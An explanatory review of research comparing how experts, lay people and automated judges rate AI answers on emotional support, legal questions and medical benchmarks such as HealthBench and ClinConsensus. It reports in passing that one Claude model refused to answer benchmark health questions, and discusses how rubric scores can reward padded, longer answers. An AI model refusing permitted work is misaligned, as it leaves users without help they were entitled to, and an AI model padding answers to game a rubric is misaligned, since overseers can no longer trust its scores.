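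The raters answered 21 questions, such as whether a supporter encouraged the other person to say more. The experts agreed with one another fairly well, with a median weighted kappa of 0.58. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts' median rating about as closely, at 0.60, but the crowd workers agreed with it less, at 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its table of results supports 0.33.) Crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

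In one conversation, a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Four crowd workers classified the remark in four ways: as validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to say more, showing understanding, and dismissing their emotions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers give supporters credit for good intentions, whereas experts judge the words.

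In one set of conversations about problems at work, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding in 48% of those that experts considered dismissive. The experts never disagreed among themselves in this way. The comparison is somewhat unfair because up to 11 crowd workers rated each conversation, which made it more likely that at least one would disagree.

Dismissal was also Gemini's worst question, with a kappa of 0.17 against the experts, hardly better than the crowd's 0.12. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.51. Gemini matched the experts well overall, but neither it nor the crowd workers reliably identified dismissive replies.

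In one set of conversations, people seeking support had reported how understood, accepted or cared for a reply made them feel, and crowd workers' ratings agreed with these reports more closely than experts' ratings did. On the six questions where Kumar and colleagues could compare the ratings, the median kappa with these reports was 0.33 for crowd workers and 0.11 for experts. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowd workers and the people seeking support may both simply have been generous, which would make their ratings look alike.

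Lay people can also recognise good support in some settings. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, a 2026 study by several of the same researchers, found that participants reliably judged replies as more empathic when the replies met established criteria for empathic communication.

These results are a reason to ask lay raters, or better still the people who wanted support, whether a reply makes people feel understood. Their answers wouldn't establish whether the reply was good for the person who received it, since someone convinced that a friend despises them may feel most understood by an assistant that agrees.

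## Do lawyers share lay people's liking for AI legal answers?

Researchers have mostly tested lawyers and lay people separately, and in the main study of each group, raters who didn't know the source preferred the AI's legal answers. If these answers merely sounded authoritative, we would expect lawyers to like them much less than lay people do, because lawyers can check most legal advice against statutes and court decisions. Lay people rarely can, and may not know whether the planning act that an answer cites has a section 196, let alone whether that section applies to them.

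### Would lay people act on the advice?

In *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues ran three experiments with 288 adults living in the UK. The researchers prepared 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on a Reddit forum for legal advice. ChatGPT-4o answered all of them, and three lawyers each answered the six in their own speciality. In the first two experiments, participants read nine of ChatGPT's answers and nine of the lawyers', and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each one.

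| Experiment | Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.55 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.15 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.37 |

The effect size is the average gap between a participant's ratings of the two sources, divided by the standard deviation of that gap across participants. If the gaps follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.55 means about 71% of participants gave ChatGPT the higher average rating, and 0.37 means about 64% did. Participants rated ChatGPT higher in both experiments, but only by half a point or less on a nine-point scale. They felt fairly confident about acting on either kind of advice.

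When participants knew the source, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that the label changed the preference is weak (p = 0.04), and a second analysis found the ratings only 1.6 times as likely if the label mattered as if it didn't. If it did matter, people may give lawyers extra credit when they know a lawyer is advising them.

In the third experiment, another 110 people guessed whether a lawyer or ChatGPT had written each answer. Given one answer from each, they would pick out the lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some participants in the earlier experiments may therefore have suspected which answers came from ChatGPT. This is unlikely to explain why they preferred ChatGPT's answers, since people who knew the source showed no clear preference.

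Length doesn't explain the preference either. ChatGPT's replies to medical questions on public forums were much longer than the physicians', but its legal answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170. ChatGPT's answers were also harder to read, as measured by Lix, which adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with more than six letters. The lawyers' answers averaged 57, which counts as difficult, and ChatGPT's 72, which counts as very difficult. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they didn't test this.

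The task was also unusual for the lawyers, who rarely answer a client in one paragraph. Lawyers tend to hedge and present both sides, whereas ChatGPT's answers often sound confident. Only three lawyers wrote answers, all unpaid and one a co-author of the paper, so the result may partly reflect how these particular people write.

### Was the advice correct?

Schneiders and colleagues did not evaluate the accuracy of the advice, so we don't know whether participants preferred the more accurate answers. Two of the published examples show how much this could matter.

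In one question, a council had rejected someone's plan for a coloured metal fence and insisted on plain timber. The lawyer said that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its colour or material except in places such as conservation areas. ChatGPT assumed the council was entitled to insist on timber and advised the person to comply. If the lawyer was right, a person following ChatGPT's advice might have given up a fence they were allowed to build.

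Another question was about a man who got a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law", which is not the name of any UK act. ChatGPT repeated the garbled name and said that the section dealt with obstructing the road. The lawyer noticed the problem, as few lay people would, and presumed that the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. That guess may have been wrong too, because section 5(1)(a) of a different act, the Road Traffic Act 1988, covers driving over the alcohol limit.

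The Open University put six typical questions from its free law clinic to ChatGPT, Bing and Bard, and found that the answers were not always reliable or accurate. One recurring problem was which country's law the answers relied on. The study used older models than ChatGPT-4o, so we can't infer from it how lawyers would judge that model's answers.

### Sixteen contracts professors

Law professors are much better placed to notice such mistakes. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors who teach contract law at 14 American law schools. The professors supplied questions like those first-year students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40, ten each about particular cases or statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical disputes and policy. In one hypothetical, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race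 to Alcatraz, then shouts "I REVOKE!" through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there.

Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM could also consult the casebook that all the professors taught from. The researchers told both systems to write answers about as long as the professors' typically were, ideally 90 words. The professors then read pairs of answers without knowing who had written them and chose the one from each pair that they would rather give to a student. They never judged their own answers.

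The 16 professors made 2,918 comparisons, including some between two AI answers. Against the professors' answers, the AI systems had an average win rate of 75.33% (75.92% for Gemini and 74.75% for NotebookLM). All 16 professors preferred the AI answers overall, and even the one who liked them least chose them 56% of the time. Results varied much more with which professor wrote the answer than with which professor judged it. One professor's answers beat the AI's in only 3% of comparisons, and another's did so in 51%. A Bradley-Terry ranking placed the best professor between the two AI systems.

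Professors could also flag an answer as so poor that it would harm a student's learning. On average, they flagged 3.53% of AI answers and 12.06% of professors' answers. The rates for individual professors' answers ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so at least one professor had a lower rate than either AI system. A confusing but legally correct answer could be flagged, so these rates don't show how often AI advice would harm a client.

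Still, these raters knew the subject, and they liked the AI's answers and found fewer serious problems in them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI legal answers appeal only to people who can't check them. The raters may not have checked each answer closely, though, since the researchers told them to expect to spend about 45 seconds on a comparison and to go with their "holistic judgment".

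### Did the professors share a standard?

Two good lawyers can reach opposite conclusions about a hypothetical dispute, so there is often no answer key to grade against. Salinas and colleagues argue that professors still share a professional standard for what counts as a good answer. If so, professors comparing the same two answers should pick the same one more often than their general preference for AI answers would explain.

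To test this, the researchers took pairs of one Gemini answer and one professor's answer that at least two professors had judged. They calculated how often two professors agreed, then compared this with a minimum:

minimum agreement = |1 − 2 × share of professors who chose Gemini|

Agreement was usually well above the minimum, which Salinas and colleagues interpret as evidence of a shared standard. But this test is too easy to pass. Agreement can never fall below the minimum, whatever the split, and it can far exceed the minimum even when nobody applies a standard. For example, if ten professors each chose by tossing a coin and split five to five, 20 of the 45 possible pairs would agree, or 44%, while the minimum would be |1 − 2 × 0.5| = 0.

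A better benchmark is the chance agreement used to calculate kappa. If each professor independently chose Gemini at its overall win rate of about 76%, two professors would agree in about 63% of cases. Using Gemini's win rates for each kind of question gives these figures:

| Kind of question | Observed agreement | Expected from independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 77% | 62–65% |
| Cases and statutes | 68% | 65% |
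| Hypothetical disputes | 65% | 62% |
| Doctrine | 65% | 62–65% |

The professors agreed clearly more than chance would predict on policy questions, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.4. For the other three kinds of question, kappa was about 0.1 or lower, so apart from their general preference for Gemini, two professors who judged the same pair agreed little more often than they would by chance. These estimates are rough, because the pairs that several professors judged may have had different win rates from the rest.

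Another analysis in the study gives somewhat better evidence for a shared standard. Professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over the AI's if other professors had rated that colleague's answers highly. This was true whether the professors choosing had written strong or weak answers themselves. The strongest writers were also no more critical of the AI than the others, as they might have been if only the best lawyers could see its flaws.

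Agreement of this kind could mean that the professors all recognised sound legal reasoning, or that they all liked longer answers.

### Length, style and content

Salinas and colleagues therefore examined how much of the AI's advantage came from the way its answers were written. They used software to measure seven features of each answer: length, reading ease, organisation, nuance, confidence, references to legal authorities, and pedagogical support, such as questions that prompt the student to think.

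Length was the strongest predictor of which answer won. An answer one standard deviation longer (on a logarithmic scale) had almost twice the odds of winning. Answers that were easier to read or offered more pedagogical support were less likely to win, and the other four features made no significant difference. The professors, like the lay participants in the British experiments, tended to favour the harder text. But the difficulty itself may not have caused either group's preference, since a more precise legal answer may need longer words.

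The researchers then used these seven features to predict how often the AI's answers would win. The AI's answers won more often than predicted, especially in the comparisons where, based on their features, they were least likely to win. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the features explain only part of the advantage and that content plausibly accounts for some of the rest.

That seems likely, but the analysis can't establish it. The software counted words, question marks and typical phrases, but readers might also prefer an answer for its well-chosen example or smooth transitions. To separate style from content, the researchers could have had an editor polish the professors' answers without changing the law in them, then repeated the comparisons.

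### Three minutes and no research

The professors were told to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to do no research. These limits are realistic for a student's question after class, but answers written this way don't show how AI compares with a lawyer's best work. In medicine, hospital physicians almost always preferred a German drug information centre's replies to GPT-3.5's. The centre's staff spent 30 to 120 minutes on each reply.

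Newer AI systems can outscore lawyers even when the lawyers have more time. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), experienced lawyers from an American firm had two weeks to answer 200 legal research questions, using any tools except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and suitability 10%. The lawyers scored 69%, while the four AI products, including ChatGPT, scored between 74% and 78%.

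The AI products' average score was higher than the lawyers' on three-quarters of the questions, by an average of 31 percentage points. Where the lawyers scored higher, the average gap was 9 points. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, particularly where an answer depended on context or on combining several sources. They also received fewer scores of zero. According to Vals AI, the lawyers often gave short, correct answers that left out something in the reference answer, so their scores might understate how satisfied a client who wanted a brief reply would have been.

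These results also need some caution because Vals AI, a commercial evaluator of AI products, has at least one of the tested companies as a customer and let companies withdraw before publication. Two weeks also may not have been long for 200 questions, depending on how many lawyers shared them.

The study also covered a narrow group of professors and a narrow subject. The researchers invited 60 professors, and the 16 who took part were more likely than the others to teach at a top-ranked school. The questions were about first-year contract law, which textbooks cover thoroughly. The professors labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer and only ten as lacking one, so much of the study tested knowledge of settled law. The AI did about equally well on every kind of question, but the study could easily have missed a difference with so few unsettled questions.

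Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM were current in August 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. Salinas and colleagues used an automated judge to compare the professors with more systems, including Claude Opus 4.7, and it ranked every system above the professors. But automated judges can be lenient about legal reasoning, as *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found on a Polish legal examination.

### Long examination answers

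Legal experts have been far less impressed by AI's longer arguments. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave three models 21 questions from the written part of the exam, which Japan's future judges, prosecutors and attorneys must pass. Each question describes a complicated situation, such as a dispute over an order of matsutake mushrooms, and candidates must identify the legal issues and argue them.

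The models were GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus. Each answered every question once without help, once when given sample answers, and once when given sample answers and the relevant statutes. Seven members of a Japanese law faculty, one for each subject, graded the 189 answers by the examination's standards.

The answers averaged 25.6 out of 100, barely above the 25 points a candidate needs to avoid failing outright. The graders rated 162 answers "poor", 17 "adequate", ten "good" and none "excellent". Claude 3 Opus did best when it had both the sample answers and the statutes, averaging 37.1. Supplying the statutes reduced complaints about missing or incorrect law. But about 30% of the graders' comments criticised how the models applied the law to the facts, and supplying sample answers and statutes did little to improve this.

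A law graduate separately checked every law and precedent the answers mentioned. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (67%) were false, meaning the precedent didn't match a real one or the answer misquoted it. The rate for laws was 15%. Without any help, o3 got about 35% of its references wrong and GPT-4o about 12%, yet the graders gave o3 the higher average, 29.8 to 16.2. One reason may be that o3 also cited far more correct references. The graders mentioned invented laws or precedents in their comments on only seven answers, all by o3. Comments were optional, so the graders may have noticed more, but a high mark from an expert doesn't guarantee that the citations are real.

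The Japanese grades don't contradict the American professors' preferences, because a panel can prefer an AI's answer to a hurried human one even if both are poor. Choi and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the AI's, and they warn against comparing their scores with those of real candidates. Each subject had one grader, so a strict grader could also have lowered that subject's scores.

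Several other differences could help explain the gap. The Japanese questions required long arguments, whereas Gemini's answers were limited to 155 words, which left little room to invent precedents. Japanese law probably makes up a smaller share of the models' training data than American law. The models tested on the Japanese questions were also older on the whole, with Claude 3 Opus dating from early 2024. Current models might do considerably better on those questions, but the American study doesn't show this because it didn't test long arguments.

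### Lawyers and lay people on the same answers

A short search found no study in which lawyers and lay people rated the same AI legal answers. Hagan's *Measuring What Matters* comes closest. In it, 46 community members tried AI tools for legal help and described how useful and trustworthy they found them. Separately, 21 legal professionals ranked what matters in a legal answer, and legal experts rated real AI answers.

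Both groups gave citations fairly low priority, which might surprise lawyers. Most users never read them and would rather know what to do next. Hagan also found that the most harmful errors concerned procedure, such as naming the wrong court or filing deadline. A tenant facing eviction can tell whether an answer gives clear steps, but probably not whether the deadline in the first step is correct. Even accurate advice can be dangerous without a warning. For example, many American states let tenants withhold rent if the landlord won't make repairs, but a tenant who gets the procedure wrong may be evicted.

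Lawyers and lay people also differ in what they expect courts to enforce. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) draws on an earlier study that asked both groups the same questions about contracts. Lay people thought hidden fees were unfair but expected courts to enforce them, while legal professionals were more sceptical. A lay reader might therefore accept an answer saying they must pay such a fee, when a lawyer would question it.

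We can't tell how far lawyers share lay people's liking for AI legal answers without ratings of the same answers from both groups. The British participants rated their willingness to act on ChatGPT's advice, while the American professors chose which answers to show students. The half-point difference in the first study therefore can't be compared with the 75% win rate in the second. Both groups may like the same answers for the same good reasons, but it is equally possible that the British participants were willing to act on advice that a solicitor would have told them to ignore.

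Schneiders and colleagues have already published much of the material needed to find out: all 18 questions, both answers to each, and every participant's ratings. Solicitors could mark the legal errors in those 36 answers without knowing who wrote them, and researchers could then check whether lay participants felt less confident about acting on the answers with serious errors.

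## How do physician-written rubrics work, and what do they measure?

Experts write a rubric once, and an automated judge can then apply it to any number of answers. Solicitors marking the errors in those 36 legal answers, by contrast, would have to start again whenever a new model came out. Two large medical tests use rubrics with an automated judge, but they calculate the score differently, which can decide whether an answer passes or fails.

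### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 realistic scenarios, which span 26 specialties and 49 languages. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compare HealthBench with their own Chinese test. They report that language models generated most of HealthBench's conversations and that the doctors wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

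Each conversation ends with a message from a user, who may be a patient or a clinician, and the assistant has to write the next reply. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain how the scoring works. They work for Synduct, a company that was testing its own medical assistant, so their comparisons with rival products deserve some suspicion, but their account of the rules is useful. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria describe things a good answer does, and negative ones describe mistakes or harmful advice. Each criterion also belongs to one of five categories:

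- accuracy
- completeness
- context awareness, such as asking for a missing detail
- communication quality
- instruction following

Lay readers can largely judge the last two for themselves, but checking the first two mostly takes an expert, so two assistants with the same total score may have quite different strengths.

Most criteria apply to a single conversation, such as whether the answer recommends a particular dose. Another 34, called consensus criteria, recur across many conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion, with no partial credit. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) note in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

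### A worked example

An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned:

score = points for all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points

Take the question from the first section about whether the body gets rid of blood clots by itself. A physician might write this invented rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that chest pain or breathlessness calls for emergency care | +10 |
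| Explains that the body gradually dissolves clots | +5 |
| Explains that blood thinners keep a clot from growing | +5 |
| States that blood thinners break clots apart | −8 |

Suppose an answer gives the warning and explains that the body dissolves clots, but states that blood thinners break them apart. It meets the first two criteria and the last:

(10 + 5 − 8) ÷ (10 + 5 + 5) = 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35

Deleting the false statement would raise the score to 0.75, and adding the correct explanation would raise it to 1. The answer in the first section made the same mistake and gave no warning, so it would earn 5 − 8 = −3 points. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a procedure that changes negative scores to zero, so that answer would score the same as a blank answer or one with several worse mistakes.

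The weights are a matter of judgment. A physician who thought the false statement deserved −10 would give the same answer 0.25 instead of 0.35. The rubric also covers only what its author anticipated. No criterion mentions stopping prescribed medicine, so the answer would have lost no points for telling the person to do that, even though a physician reading it would have noticed at once.

One of the real conversations shows how an author can make a single point nearly compulsory. A user wrote that a patient with haemophilia had a bleeding joint and falling blood pressure, even after treatment with clotting factor. Synduct's assistant recommended fluids and more clotting factor but didn't tell the user to call for emergency help. Ravichandran and colleagues list four criteria:

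| Criterion | Points | Earned |
|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| Mentions fluids | +7 | +7 |
| Gives specific doses of clotting factor | +8 | 0 |

The answer earned −3 of 25 points, so its score becomes zero. An immediate instruction to call for help would have raised it to 17 of 25, or 0.68. Omitting that instruction both lost the reward and incurred a penalty, and the rest of the answer could not make up for the loss.

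Other rubrics are more lenient. In another conversation, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis was deteriorating fast and their oxygen was still dropping. The assistant suggested a drug regimen, better airflow and breathing techniques, but again did not give an early and clear emergency referral. It earned 0 of 5 points for the referral and 5 of 5 for being relevant and not asking unnecessary questions, so it scored 0.5, though a clinician at the bedside might have called the answer a failure.

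### A minimum number of criteria

Zheng and colleagues object to this kind of scoring because an answer can earn scattered points while leaving out essential checks or decisions. Their own test, ClinConsensus, comes from Alibaba and contains 2,500 cases from Chinese clinical practice. Each case has 30 equally weighted criteria and no negative points. Physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case, almost 30,000 hours in total.

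An answer that meets fewer than ten criteria gets no credit. From ten upwards, the score is:

score = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21

The figures below compare this with simply taking the share of criteria met:

| Criteria met | Share of criteria | Score with threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30% | 0% |
| 10 | 33% | 5% |
| 16 | 53% | 33% |
| 20 | 67% | 52% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

To choose the threshold, the researchers had physicians from leading hospitals answer 285 randomly selected cases. Other physicians graded those answers, which met an average of 10.19 criteria. The median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have received no credit. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe the threshold as a reference point for coverage, not a standard of clinical safety.

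The two methods can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders. Imagine that the question about blood clots had a second rubric with 30 criteria in the style of ClinConsensus:

| Answer | Invented four-item rubric | 30 criteria with threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Short: gives the warning and both correct explanations, meeting 3 of the 30 criteria | 100% | 0% |
| Long: explains that the body dissolves clots and meets 19 other criteria, but gives no warning and says that blood thinners break clots apart | 0% | 52% |

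The short answer fails the longer rubric because it covers too little. The long answer passes because meeting any ten criteria is enough, and a false statement loses the answer only the criterion it fails to meet. A threshold alone therefore makes a test stricter about incomplete answers but not about dangerous ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights ignore how serious an error is, and leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

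Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the main grader. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting 52.1% of the criteria and scoring 32.9% with the threshold. Grok 4.1 Fast did worst, with 39.6% and 17.8%. The gap between the two figures was 19 to 22 points for every model. The researchers treat it as a sign that many answers pick up isolated points without reaching the threshold, but the formula would produce a similar gap even if every answer reached it. GPT-5.2 met 15.6 criteria on average. If each of its answers had met exactly that many, its score would still have been (15.6 − 9) ÷ 21, or about 32%.

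The near misses are better evidence. In 2,608 of the 27,500 answers, or about 9%, a model met eight or nine criteria and received no credit. The models also met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as including a disclaimer or communicating clearly, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical content of the case. In one case, a cancer patient had suspected lung inflammation as a side effect of immunotherapy, and all 11 models left out the same specialist tests and treatment steps, an omission few lay raters would have noticed.

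The average score was about 24% both for cases written for lay people and for those written for professionals. All the scores are lower than they would be for typical questions because the researchers had removed cases on which three earlier models did well.

### Why did physicians score below the models?

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers three things clinicians use chatbots for: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations as well as the rubrics. For comparison, OpenAI also had physicians answer questions in their own specialty, with as much time as they wanted and access to the web, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

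| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians is a free version of ChatGPT that can search millions of medical sources. The same underlying model scored 11 points lower outside this product, though it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the search tools.

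Newer models have scored higher. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, lists 63.4 for Astra, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 56.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra's figure is doubtful. OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench results on September 22 because it had misconfigured the earlier tests, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The September scores are also adjusted for length, so they may not be directly comparable with those from April.

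GPT-5.4 scored higher than physicians in April and may give better advice in some cases. But the score depends on what an answer includes, and physicians tend to write less. A specialist replying to a colleague may leave out what the colleague already knows, and can lose points for each omission. Leaving things out can be good practice. In the German drug information study, for instance, physicians almost always preferred the human replies to ChatGPT's much longer ones.

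Physicians graded the answers of 11 models on 250 of the cases in ClinConsensus. The models met just over half of the criteria, while the physicians' own answers met 34%. The physicians probably knew many of the points they left out, but didn't think to write them down or didn't think them worth writing down. A doctor at a leading Chinese hospital should know more than a third of what an ordinary case requires, so these percentages shouldn't be read as measures of clinical ability. Most of the physicians in the group that wrote and graded these answers were also residents, who are still in training, and more senior doctors might have covered more.

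HealthBench Professional also doesn't test most of what clinicians do, because it measures a single written reply. Clinicians examine patients, notice when someone looks ill, ask follow-up questions and change the plan when a test comes back.

The comparison still has some value despite these points, and OpenAI's selection of examples should have hurt the models more than the physicians. About a third of the examples came from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5.

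Physicians have also preferred a model's answers in a comparison that doesn't appear to have relied on counting criteria. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses to representative health conversations. Other physicians had written some of the responses, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The panel rated responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, higher than the physicians' responses for accuracy, completeness, communication and the other qualities it considered. It also found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed. OpenAI doesn't report whether the panel knew which responses came from a model. Still, these results make it harder to attribute the whole difference in rubric scores to long answers.

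Low scores don't show that the models' answers were dangerous either. Before ChatGPT for Clinicians launched, doctors tried it on 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to The Decoder. The same product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional. Much of the difference must come from the benchmark's choice of hard conversations, but an answer can also be safe and accurate while leaving out much of what a rubric lists.

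### Opinion or guidelines?

Mutisya and colleagues criticise evaluations that rely on expert opinion instead of clinical practice guidelines whose versions can be tracked. Borgohain and Mariathas report that Mutisya's group suggests relying on opinion may increase disagreement among physicians. Opinion can also be out of date or reflect local habit. If a rubric's author believes in an outdated treatment, an assistant that correctly follows the current guideline will lose points.

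Opinion plays a large part in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify its consensus criteria as factual, procedural or normative (expressing a judgment about what an answer ought to do). By majority vote, about 70% were normative. Individually, the models classified 71% to 91% as normative, so the exact share is uncertain. Physicians who graded answers disagreed slightly more on criteria with more normative wording, but the wording explained only about 1% of the disagreement. Replacing opinions with guidelines might therefore improve agreement less than Mutisya and colleagues hope, although it could still make the rubrics more correct.

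Guidelines also can't cover everything a rubric needs to. They may specify which drug to use for high blood pressure, but not how to explain it to a frightened patient or how early in the answer a warning should appear. Physicians' judgment is the best evidence available for some of these questions, and patients' judgment for others.

Where guidelines do apply, they differ between countries. ClinConsensus has a bank of 73 general criteria that physicians consult when they write the rubric for a case. One gives Chinese guidelines priority over those from elsewhere, and another rules out recommending drugs that China's regulator hasn't approved. An answer that is correct in Germany could lose points for either reason. That is sensible in a test for Chinese patients, but it means a high score shows conformity with one country's medicine. A few criteria in the bank have little to do with the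 answer. One is whether the developer has set up a way for users to give feedback, which nobody could tell from reading the answer.

### Longer lists, higher scores

Most criteria reward an answer for including something, so an assistant that lists every possible cause, test and precaution is likely to score higher than one that lists only the three that matter. The threshold in ClinConsensus increases this reward once an answer has met ten criteria. Each additional criterion then raises the score by 4.8 points, compared with 3.3 points if the score were the share of criteria met.

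HealthBench has some protection against rewarding answers just for being long. Its criteria for communication quality can penalise a badly organised answer, and one of its seven groups of conversations tests whether the amount of detail suits the question. OpenAI's adjustment for length on HealthBench Professional addresses the problem more directly. Zheng and colleagues also checked their results against length and concluded that their score doesn't just measure how long an answer is. They found that models rarely reached the threshold by padding, since only about 1% of the answers that reached it had met no case-specific criteria.

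That rules out the crudest padding, such as disclaimers and polite phrases, but not an answer with 25 relevant points that a worried person can't sort through. In the Chinese cancer study, patients rated GPT-4's replies about treatment decisions as much less complete than their oncologists', although the specialists found the two about equally complete. A rubric written only by physicians would probably have produced ratings closer to the specialists'. Patients could write some of the criteria, for instance that the answer should say what to do today.

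### Who writes the test

OpenAI designed HealthBench, recruited the physicians, tests its own models on it and uses its models to grade the answers. Its physicians review hundreds of thousands of example model responses, and OpenAI says their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria. Even without cheating, the company's idea of a good health answer could shape both its models and the test. An assistant built on a different idea, perhaps one that gives shorter answers and asks more questions, might score lower even if its answers are just as good. The risk grows if developers also use such rubrics in training.

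OpenAI has published HealthBench Professional and its data, so outsiders can inspect the criteria and run the test. In the company's September table, Claude Fable 5 scores slightly higher than OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI tested the Claude models itself and used GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer, the testers substituted Opus 5, so Fable 5.1's score of 58.1 partly reflects Opus 5's answers.

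OpenAI's models also rank high on tests from other organisations. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, two of which were tested in ClinConsensus, yet GPT-5.2 came first. The main grader was again an OpenAI model, but Zheng and colleagues also trained a smaller grader on physicians' verdicts, and the two graders' rankings shared two of the top three models and four of the top five. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also cites outside evaluations, such as Stanford's MedHELM, where its models rank at the top. So the high rank of OpenAI's models probably isn't just a product of its own test, but the exact size of one model's lead over another could be.

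### Do higher scores mean better decisions?

A rubric grades the text of an answer, but users benefit only if they understand the answer, believe the right parts of it and act on them.

There is some evidence that medical AI can improve clinicians' decisions. In a test by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, clinicians who used an assistant called AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors (Ravichandran et al.). But patients, unlike clinicians, often can't recognise and ignore a bad suggestion.

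The results have been much less encouraging for the general public. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as whether to call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever source they would normally use.

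| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than those without one on either task. The models could identify nearly every condition, but users often left out important symptoms, and when a model did mention the right condition, users didn't always include it in their final answer.

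Bean and colleagues found that neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would do. This is a serious warning for anyone who treats a test score as a measure of benefit, but it isn't direct evidence against rubrics, because the study didn't compare HealthBench scores with people's decisions. HealthBench also rewards some of the behaviour that might have helped, such as asking for missing details and putting urgent advice first. The models in the study were older than any in the HealthBench Professional table, and the participants were acting out somebody else's illness, so they may have paid less attention than they would to their own.

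HealthBench can't measure failures that occur after the chatbot replies. Its conversations end with the assistant's message, so no user has to decide whether to call an ambulance. A question such as "Does the pain spread to your arm?" may earn full marks for seeking context, but whether it helps depends on how the patient replies and what the assistant does next.

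## How far do experts agree with one another, and can an automated judge stand in for them?

Two physicians can grade the same answer differently, and so can two patients. The comparisons so far have mostly treated physicians, lawyers and patients as groups that each hold one view, but disagreement within a group makes a gap between groups harder to interpret. It also makes automated judges harder to assess. HealthBench's grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, which is reassuring only if they agree reasonably well.

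### How noise can look like a difference of opinion

Suppose that a physician and a patient each score the same 100 answers, and that their scores have a correlation of 0.42. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. The two people seem to value quite different things. But each person's scores also contain random error, perhaps because they were tired or skimmed an answer, and random error weakens a correlation. Statisticians call this attenuation:

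observed correlation = true correlation × √(physician's reliability × patient's reliability)

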